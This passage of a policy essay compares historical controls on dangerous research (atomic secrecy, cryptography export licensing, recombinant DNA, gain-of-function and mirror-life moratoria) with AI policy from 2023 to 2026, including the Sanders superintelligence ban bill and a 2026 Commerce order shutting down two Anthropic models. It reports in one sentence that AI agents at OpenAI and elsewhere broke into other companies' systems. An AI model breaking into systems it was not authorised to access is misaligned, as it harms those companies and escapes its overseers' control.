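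The 1979 Progressive case does not show that the predicted harm was imaginary. Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs before 1979, so none of them needed Howard Morland's article. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, though many experts doubt it, and North Korea tested what was probably one in 2017. Nobody outside those programmes can say whether the article saved either country any time. The case is also weak evidence about the effects of publishing more detailed secrets, such as exact dimensions and manufacturing methods, which Morland did not have. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether information can be secret from the moment it is created.

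### One person's decision

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the greatest constitutional damage came from the weapons themselves. In her account, the American constitution divides the decision to go to war between Congress, which has to declare it, and citizens, who have to be willing to fight it in large numbers, so either can stop a president. But a president can order a nuclear attack without a vote or an army, and no other official has a legal right to veto it. Scarry concludes that these weapons are incompatible with democracy and that governments should abolish them.

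The history of sole launch authority is more complicated than Cremer and Kemp's account, which treats it as a product of the fear of nuclear war. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that nobody was to drop another atomic bomb without his order. Wellerstein and other historians see this as the start of presidential control, and its purpose was to restrain the generals. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, so the decision did not always rest with one person.

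Speed became the main justification for sole authority once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour. A president who had to wait for Congress might not be able to retaliate. This is a serious argument, but it applies only to an attack already under way. A president considering a first strike usually has time to consult someone, yet has the same sole authority. Bills first introduced in 2016 would require a declaration of war by Congress before a nuclear first strike, but Congress has not passed them. Sole authority plainly extends further than the need for speed can justify, and Scarry's argument is strong on this point even for readers who think deterrence is necessary.

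### What secrecy delayed

Despite American secrecy, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had expected. The design closely followed the American one, thanks to Klaus Fuchs and other spies. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. If so, perfect secrecy would have gained the United States only two or three years, though that might have mattered a great deal in a crisis.

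Secrecy also failed to stop a friendly country from getting the bomb. British scientists had helped to build the first one, but the Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American information. Britain then developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how far secrecy could protect a design. It asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. The result suggests that keeping ideas secret offers limited protection, although the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium or build the bomb.

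That last difficulty is the strongest part of the defenders' case. Making bomb fuel takes large plants, a lot of money and skills that people learn mostly by practice, and a government can watch and restrict all of these. Secrecy about the plants adds to the difficulty. Pakistan's enrichment programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan stole from the Netherlands in the 1970s, which suggests that Pakistan could not easily have worked them out itself. Openness also had drawbacks. In 1955 the United States and other countries published much of what they knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel, and India later used that method to obtain the plutonium for its 1974 test.

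The defenders' other strong evidence is the small number of nuclear states. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. There are nine today, and no terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb. Secrecy helped, but so did the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspections, American promises to defend allies, and pressure on governments that came close, and nobody has found a good way to separate secrecy's effect from the others. From the record, I think access to materials mattered most, since several countries that knew how to make a bomb chose not to make the fuel.

 

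### What secrecy cost

The burden of secrecy fell on scientists first. In the late 1940s officials declassified so little that physicists often could not tell what the Atomic Energy Act allowed them to publish. Governments kept research on controlled fusion, a possible source of energy, secret until 1958. When American, British and Soviet researchers then compared their work, they found they had been separately struggling with many of the same problems. Current rules list the main branch of fusion research as open.

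Secrecy also kept the public out of some of the largest decisions. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Most of them wrote that its "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. But their report was secret, so hardly anyone could argue its case for restraint publicly. Truman heard mainly from a handful of officials, and in January 1950 he decided to go ahead, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one first.

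The clearest abuse of atomic secrecy was its use to hide medical experiments. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and its successor injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most of whom did not know what they were receiving. In an April 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission instructed staff to classify documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to the danger of nuclear war. The memorandum became widely known only in the 1990s, when a presidential committee investigated the experiments. Today's regulation forbids classification for such purposes, but outsiders must still trust officials to obey it because they cannot read the withheld documents.

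A dispute over plutonium shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The government plans to spend more than $30 billion on factories in New Mexico and South Carolina to make new plutonium cores for warheads, partly because the old ones are ageing. It withheld important parts of a scientific study of that ageing until August 2026, releasing them after a records request. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) reports that the study's summary describes the cores as beginning to age but still adequate, and nevertheless recommends making new ones. Opponents and officials both claim that the study supports them. Fretwell does not say whether the withheld parts were Restricted Data, and they may have contained details that deserved protection. But the conclusion about the cores' condition revealed no bomb design, and the public needed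 it to judge whether the factories were worth the money.

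## Case histories: controls on cryptography and on dangerous biology

Governments could guard plutonium and enriched uranium even when ideas about the bomb leaked, but cryptography and biology have no comparable scarce material to guard. A cipher is mathematics that any computer can run, and a virus copies itself. Anyone who wants to hold back either field therefore has to restrict researchers and what they publish.

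### The NSA and the academics

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had almost no competition in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Each person picks a secret number, uses it in a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, and sends the other the result. Each then combines the result they receive with their own secret number. This gives both people the same key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out.

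An internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) records that the agency regarded public-key cryptography as classified, though it accepted that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had used no secret material. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, that such work might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him but couldn't go to jail for him. That October Hellman presented his students' papers in their place, and the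 government took no action.

In 1978 the US patent office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, end date or instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the office withdrew Davida's order in June, about two months after he received it, and the engineers' order in October.

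Inman's first choice was a law like the Atomic Energy Act. In a 1979 statement reproduced by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, he called unrestrained public discussion of cryptography a "very real and critical danger" to American signals intelligence. But the NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of limiting academic freedom. Legislators knew of the atomic precedent, since House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered invention secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data in one report.

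Nobody in this dispute claimed that codes endangered human survival. Wallerstein explains that officials feared foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, or notice the weaknesses in the ones they had. They also worried that some American equipment, which dated from just after the Second World War, might not stay secure as published research advanced. These were real harms to national security, but outsiders couldn't check how large they were because the evidence was secret.

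Without a law, Inman had to ask for cooperation. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, none of whom had sought clearances for the task, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. The group proposed a trial in which authors would voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. Authors who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, but would not have to follow the panel's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

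By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The review system lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had pointed out that the system suited cryptography because the field was unusually small, with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another and fewer than 100 papers a year.

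The NSA had more success where its work was less visible to the public. It reviewed grant applications and influenced the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks used widely. The agency wanted to cut the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and settled on 56 with IBM, which had designed the cipher. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 256 times quicker to find by trial and error than a 64-bit one. Inman publicly called the charge that the NSA had tampered with the standard "totally false", a denial that Corrigan-Gibbs judges misleading at best.

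Inman later said that foreign users had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He also came to agree with Hellman that weak commercial encryption was itself a danger to national security, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. Hellman had given another reason for publishing in 1977. Without good public codes, he wrote, computers might accidentally lead to the kind of surveillance found in a police state. If he was right, the restrictions held back a technology that protects people from the kind of government Thiel and Caplan fear.

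### Licences for software

Export law restrained cryptography for much longer than the secrecy orders or the review did. The State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer to sell it abroad. For most of the 1990s, the government readily approved software for export only if its keys were about 40 bits long. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley cracked a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using the university's workstations.

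The rules also covered technical data. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials had applied these rules to research presented at open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer export a printed book of encryption programs but refused him permission to send the same programs on a disk.

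In June 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and was told that he did. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) observes that licensing decisions almost never reached a court unless an exporter claimed a violation of constitutional rights. Bernstein made that claim, and the trial judge ruled for him in 1996 and again in August 1997. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* notes that she suspended her second order while the government appealed.

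In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed with her. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules amounted to licensing scientific expression before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, summarises what Fletcher said a lawful system would need. Any delay must have a short, fixed limit, and there must be a quick appeal to a judge in which the censor has to prove the need for suppression. The invention secrecy orders of 1978 would not have met either requirement.

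Her ruling lasted less than five months before Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. By then the government was relaxing its controls. It had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export list at the end of 1996, and it announced much looser rules two weeks before Hug's order. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review, and programmers could post open source code after notifying the government. The larger panel never decided the case.

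Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the litigation. American firms were losing sales to foreign rivals that offered stronger encryption, and many members of Congress had sponsored bills to loosen the controls. But Bernstein's case gave officials a reason to settle the matter before a higher court could permanently limit their powers.

### An emergency caused by an expired law

When encryption moved to the Commerce Department, the controls on it came to depend on a state of emergency. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces this to a history of temporary laws. Congress passed the first comprehensive peacetime export law in 1949, to last until 1951, then kept renewing it or replacing it with other temporary laws. From the 1970s, Congress often let the current law expire before renewing it. President Ford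 used the Trading with the Enemy Act to keep export controls in force in 1976, and later presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

The longest lapse in the export law began in 1994, and President Clinton declared an emergency that August in response. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes how annual presidential notices kept the regulations in force. Congress revived the law for ten months in 2000 and 2001, then let it lapse again, and President Bush declared a new emergency. Apart from those ten months, emergency powers sustained American export controls for nearly 24 years.

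Those dates reflect Congress's failure to pass a bill, not any sudden danger, and the emergency would have ended once Congress passed one. The sunset clause was in the ordinary statute, and each time that statute expired, the president fell back on emergency powers with weaker limits. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, largely out of concern about China, and gave it no expiry date.

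The controls are narrower than this history suggests. Fergusson and colleagues found that only 0.4% of American exports by value needed a licence in 2019, and that officials refused about 1% of applications. The Act may widen the controls, because it requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that need control. Officials' first list of candidates included artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* describes an export directive of June 2026 against two AI models. In 2020 the Commerce Department proposed controlling software for DNA synthesisers, because someone could use it to make a pathogen without buying any restricted genetic material.

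### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists restricted their own research before the government did. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

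In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated and that they had few data. They wanted the delay to last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading, and they called for an international meeting. The dangers they had in mind, cancers and infections that doctors couldn't treat, fell far short of extinction.

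About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the seven-month-old moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, others would need weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and made them binding on anyone it funded. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none.

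NIH loosened the guidelines as evidence came in. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium could not plausibly cause an epidemic. Researchers then fed or injected mice with bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice almost never became infected. NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The guidelines remain as routine laboratory regulation. Higgs could call this a small ratchet, since the field began with no special rules and now has some.

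Asilomar's critics complain that scientists who wanted to resume their work decided whether it was safe to do so. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, by contrast, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976 and appointed a review board of residents, most of whom had no scientific training. The board listened to both sides for months and recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, which the council accepted in February 1977. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to judge measures against extreme risks, as the Cambridge board did when it helped to end the halt on experiments.

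### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. NIH had funded both projects.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It argued that those details were an information hazard. The board's advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers while the government tried to find a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them.

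That proved very difficult. Freedom of information law might force the government to release the details, which were unclassified, while export controls might stop it from sharing them with foreign scientists. At the end of March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board reversed itself. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier's revision had made clearer that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, and members had heard more about how the mutations could help people monitor wild viruses. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his to *Science*, which he did under protest. Bernstein's software had been subject to the same kind of control.

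The board's reversal alone doesn't show whether the redaction was necessary. No one is known to have misused the papers since, but that is weak evidence about a rare event.

In January 2012, influenza researchers had announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers ended it themselves, saying that its aims had been met in some countries and were close to being met in others.

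### The gain-of-function pause and the order of 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. One laboratory may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, another sent out flu samples contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to trust that a dangerous new virus would stay in the laboratory.

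That October the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. It said the pause would last until the government had adopted a policy on such research, after advice from the biosecurity board and the National Academies. The board reported in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December, after three years and two months. From then on, a committee in the health department would review risky proposals one at a time. Its members' names were secret, so outsiders found it hard to assess the committee's judgement.

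To end this pause in 2017, officials only had to finish writing a policy, whereas scientists at Asilomar had to say how dangerous the experiments were. The officials could do this without settling whether the research was worth the risk. That argument returned with Covid-19, which some people believe began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, though this remains disputed.

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also cut off federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and suspended work that might fall into that category. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that such research does not protect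 anyone from pandemics and might start one through a leak.

The deadline passed with no new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. So for over a year the government had suspended research under an unfinished definition, and critics could complain both that the suspension was too vague and that officials weren't enforcing it.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

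1. A researcher who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the work could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or resist treatment, with serious consequences for society.
2. If it might, the researcher's institution weighs the risks and benefits and draws up a plan to keep the work outside the banned category.
3. A new national review body of officials and specialists advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
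4. If the work does meet the definition of dangerous research, the government will not fund it. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the old rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on what an experiment might cause. That closes an obvious loophole but leaves more to officials' judgement. The threshold is also far below extinction, since a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would meet it.

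The suspension of borderline work lasts until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. The ban on dangerous work has no condition for ending. White House officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the review body decides only whether a project falls outside the ban and cannot recommend lifting it. Most of these restrictions will not apply to privately funded laboratories unless Congress passes a law.

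### Mirror life

A footnote in the 2026 policy adds "mirror organisms" to the banned category. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. The worry is that people, animals and plants might have little defence against it, because immune systems recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, and that the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect it.

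Thirty-eight scientists warned of the dangers of mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. Several of them had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, including Adamala and Glass, who write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the research should stop unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror bacteria would not pose unacceptable risks. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

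Scientists could test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. But the most direct evidence would come from a living mirror bacterium, which they propose not to make, so the case is an inference from known biology. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, says that British government advisers are uncertain about the danger, since a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but make it worse at infecting normal cells. It adds that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned this year of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone from creating mirror life.

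Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that the moratorium has held and credits five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money was at stake, the community was small, no state was racing to get there first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. Mint thinks all five were necessary. One success can't establish that, and the 1974 moratorium held without the first condition, since the scientists at Asilomar thought they could contain most of the risk. The cryptography review gives better support for the conditions about commercial money and community size, because it collapsed once a small academic field became an industry.

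It is also too early to call this a success, because for now researchers are giving up something they could not yet have built. In 2024 the scientists estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

Of these dangers, mirror life comes closest to an existential risk. If Cremer and Kemp are right that larger fears justify stronger powers, mirror life should have led to the harshest controls. So far it has led to a voluntary moratorium, some conferences and a footnote in a funding rule. Encryption threatened nobody's survival, yet exporting it required an arms licence for decades. This is partly because the danger from mirror life is still distant. Governments also had little to gain by seizing control of mirror life, whereas the NSA had a direct interest in weak encryption.

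### Exit conditions and expert panels

One might expect a moratorium to end sooner if those who impose it state what would end it and name experts to judge when that has happened. The table begins with the measures that have ended, ordered from shortest to longest.

| Measure | Imposed by | Stated way out | Experts to judge it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order on Davida's device, 1978 | Patent office | None | None | Protests, after about two months |
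| Redaction of the H5N1 papers, 2011 | Advisory board and journals | None | The board itself | The board's reversal, after three months |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Scientists | Hazards assessed or contained | An international meeting | Asilomar, after seven months |
| Pause in H5N1 experiments, 2012 | Scientists | 60 days | None | The scientists' own decision, after a year |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | White House | A new policy after expert advice | Biosecurity board and National Academies | The new policy, after just over three years |
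| Voluntary review of cryptography papers, early 1980s | NSA and academics | A trial with no stated test | A panel, for appeals only | Growth of the field, after about a decade |
| Emergency basis for export controls, 1994 | Presidents | A new export law | None | The 2018 Act, after nearly 24 years |
| Arms-style licensing of encryption | State Department, later Commerce | None | None | Commercial and legal pressure, after decades |
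| Suspension of borderline biology, 2025 | President Trump | New policy and a working review system | None at first | Still in force after 17 months |
| Mirror life moratorium, 2024 | Scientists | Compelling evidence of safety | No official body | Still in force |

Of the eight controls that ended, only two clearly had both features, the moratorium of 1974 and the pause of 2014. They were the third and fifth shortest. Both ended far sooner than the export controls, but Davida's secrecy order, which had neither feature, ended soonest. Even if the two had been the shortest, chance alone would produce that result one time in 28. The Cambridge ban had a panel of laypeople and lasted seven months, which suggests that a panel may not need to consist of experts.

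A deeper problem with the comparison is that people who expect to lift a restriction are more likely to write down how. Berg and his colleagues wanted to get back to their experiments, so they had good reason to set a condition they could meet and to call a meeting quickly. The same impatience would probably have ended the moratorium soon even without a formal condition. The emergency behind the export controls had the clearest way to end, a vote in Congress, yet it lasted nearly a quarter century because the controls worked well enough without that vote.

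Deadlines did little by themselves. The influenza researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and the 120-day deadline in the 2025 order stretched to 441 days. Nothing happened automatically in either case when the time ran out. A sunset clause would have more force because the power would end on a set date, though the export laws show that a president may replace a lapsed power with another.

A short-lived restriction may also have ended too soon. The recombinant DNA rules were relaxed after experiments tested the feared outcome, and that decision has held up well for more than forty years. When NIH lifted the pause on federal funding for gain-of-function research in 2017, during President Trump's first term, it relied on a new procedure for a risk that nobody had managed to measure. Early in his second term, Trump cut off federal money for such research again.

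## The record in AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Nobody has yet built a mirror bacterium, but companies already sell AI systems to hundreds of millions of people, and some of those companies' leaders say that AI could end humanity. AI policy since 2023 is therefore a good place to check whether warnings of extinction lead governments to suppress technology. Only a law or a government order can force anyone to stop, but commentators often lump orders together with speeches, bills and companies' promises.

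In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year. In May the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

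President Biden issued the first binding American order that October. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, to make developers report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests, but it did not stop anyone from building anything. The order dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and systems that might evade human control, and did not mention extinction. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. This use of a crisis law ended after less than fifteen months because another party won the presidency, rather than because anyone thought the danger had shrunk.

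In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed a milder law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Emergency powers and a treaty

In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone warned that in the worst case advanced AI could threaten humanity with extinction, if someone used it as a weapon or its makers lost control of it. It proposed a new agency to license the training of powerful models, a legal limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, and emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. It also suggested that publishing the weights of powerful models might become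 a crime. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run a copy.

Gladstone's report is the kind of document the critics have in mind, because it cites the risk of extinction and proposes emergency powers in the same plan. But the government never adopted the plan, and the report carried a notice that it did not represent the department's views.

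In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Governments would ban training above a set amount of computation and gather advanced chips in places that inspectors could monitor. The proposal resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 because advanced chips, like bomb fuel, are scarce and come from a few very large factories.

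A limit on chips gradually stops working if better methods let developers do with 1,000 chips what used to take 10,000. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares said that publishing research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques should be illegal. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

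The agreement proposed by MIRI's researchers is close to what Thiel fears and to what Cremer and Kemp fear, since it combines global enforcement, censorship of science and a willingness to use force. But the researchers acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist, and no government has put it forward.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Members of Congress have gone further than any president in basing a ban on the danger of extinction. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The findings in their draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), open with warnings from experts and industry leaders about catastrophe. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez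 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites the 2023 letter and quotes Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on their willingness to slow down.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas then wrote a bill against the technology itself. They announced it on 3 September, after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere had broken into other companies' systems, and Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives those break-ins as a main reason for it. They introduced it on 23 September. The bill would do four main things:

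- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department is running and has written safety rules
- require the department's approval before anyone deploys an advanced system after that
- direct the United States to seek a worldwide ban, using export controls among other means

People who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

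What the ban would cover depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds humans across most domains. The best models arguably match people on a broad range of tasks already, so the first wording might ban products now on sale, while the second probably would not. The summary's definition also includes systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" is vague, and a president could stretch it to cover many things.

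The pause would end once the government had set up a department and written rules, but it has no fixed end date. A president could therefore prolong it indefinitely by refusing to appoint anyone, as could Congress by refusing to fund the department. The ban would end only if it were repealed.

None of this uses emergency powers. Congress would pass an ordinary statute after a public debate, as Cremer and Kemp would want, although they would also like to consult citizens directly. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It also quoted supporters from inside the industry, including a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thought the present course would most likely lead to existential catastrophe.

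### "A national emergency"

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act only a president can declare one, so the speech changed no law. No vote followed. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

Even an actual emergency declaration might not have given Sanders what he wants. IEEPA requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad, so it would give the president little power over an American company training a model in Texas. Other emergency statutes might give the president more power, but Sanders asked Congress to legislate and did not ask the president to use any of them.

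Human survival was the main theme of Bernie Sanders's prepared remarks, according to Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026). Sanders said that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20%. Among his many other reasons, Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) lists lost jobs, privacy, children's well-being, democracy and recent disruptions to banks and air travel. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* adds his claims that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to restrict them. If the bill passes, these other reasons will make it hard to tell how many of the votes for it came from fear of extinction.

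Sanders conceded that his critics might be right and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Judge Warren reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The charge of fanaticism is weaker here, because a 10% chance of extinction isn't tiny. The dispute is over whether Hinton's estimate deserves any confidence and how much an American ban would reduce the danger if other countries kept developing AI. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the second point, and notes that companies talk of raising limits on AI's abilities as safety improves, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ceiling.

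The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the speech invoked no emergency powers but that its framing would still do harm. It argued that requiring inventors to wait for permission prevents the best outcomes along with the worst, and that false alarms now will make people slower to respond to a real AI emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack. It compared Sanders's alarm to earlier fears about the millennium bug and about GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards. The GPT-2 comparison is fair, but programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, so the lack of major failures that January doesn't show that the fear was foolish.

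Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats, who won the November midterms, will control both houses and decide which bills get a vote. President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### The order of 12 June 2026

By the time Sanders spoke, the government had shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without declaring an emergency. Mythos 5 was the company's most powerful model and was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was a version of it with extra guardrails, meant for the public.

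On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered a user in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. Within hours it switched both models off worldwide.

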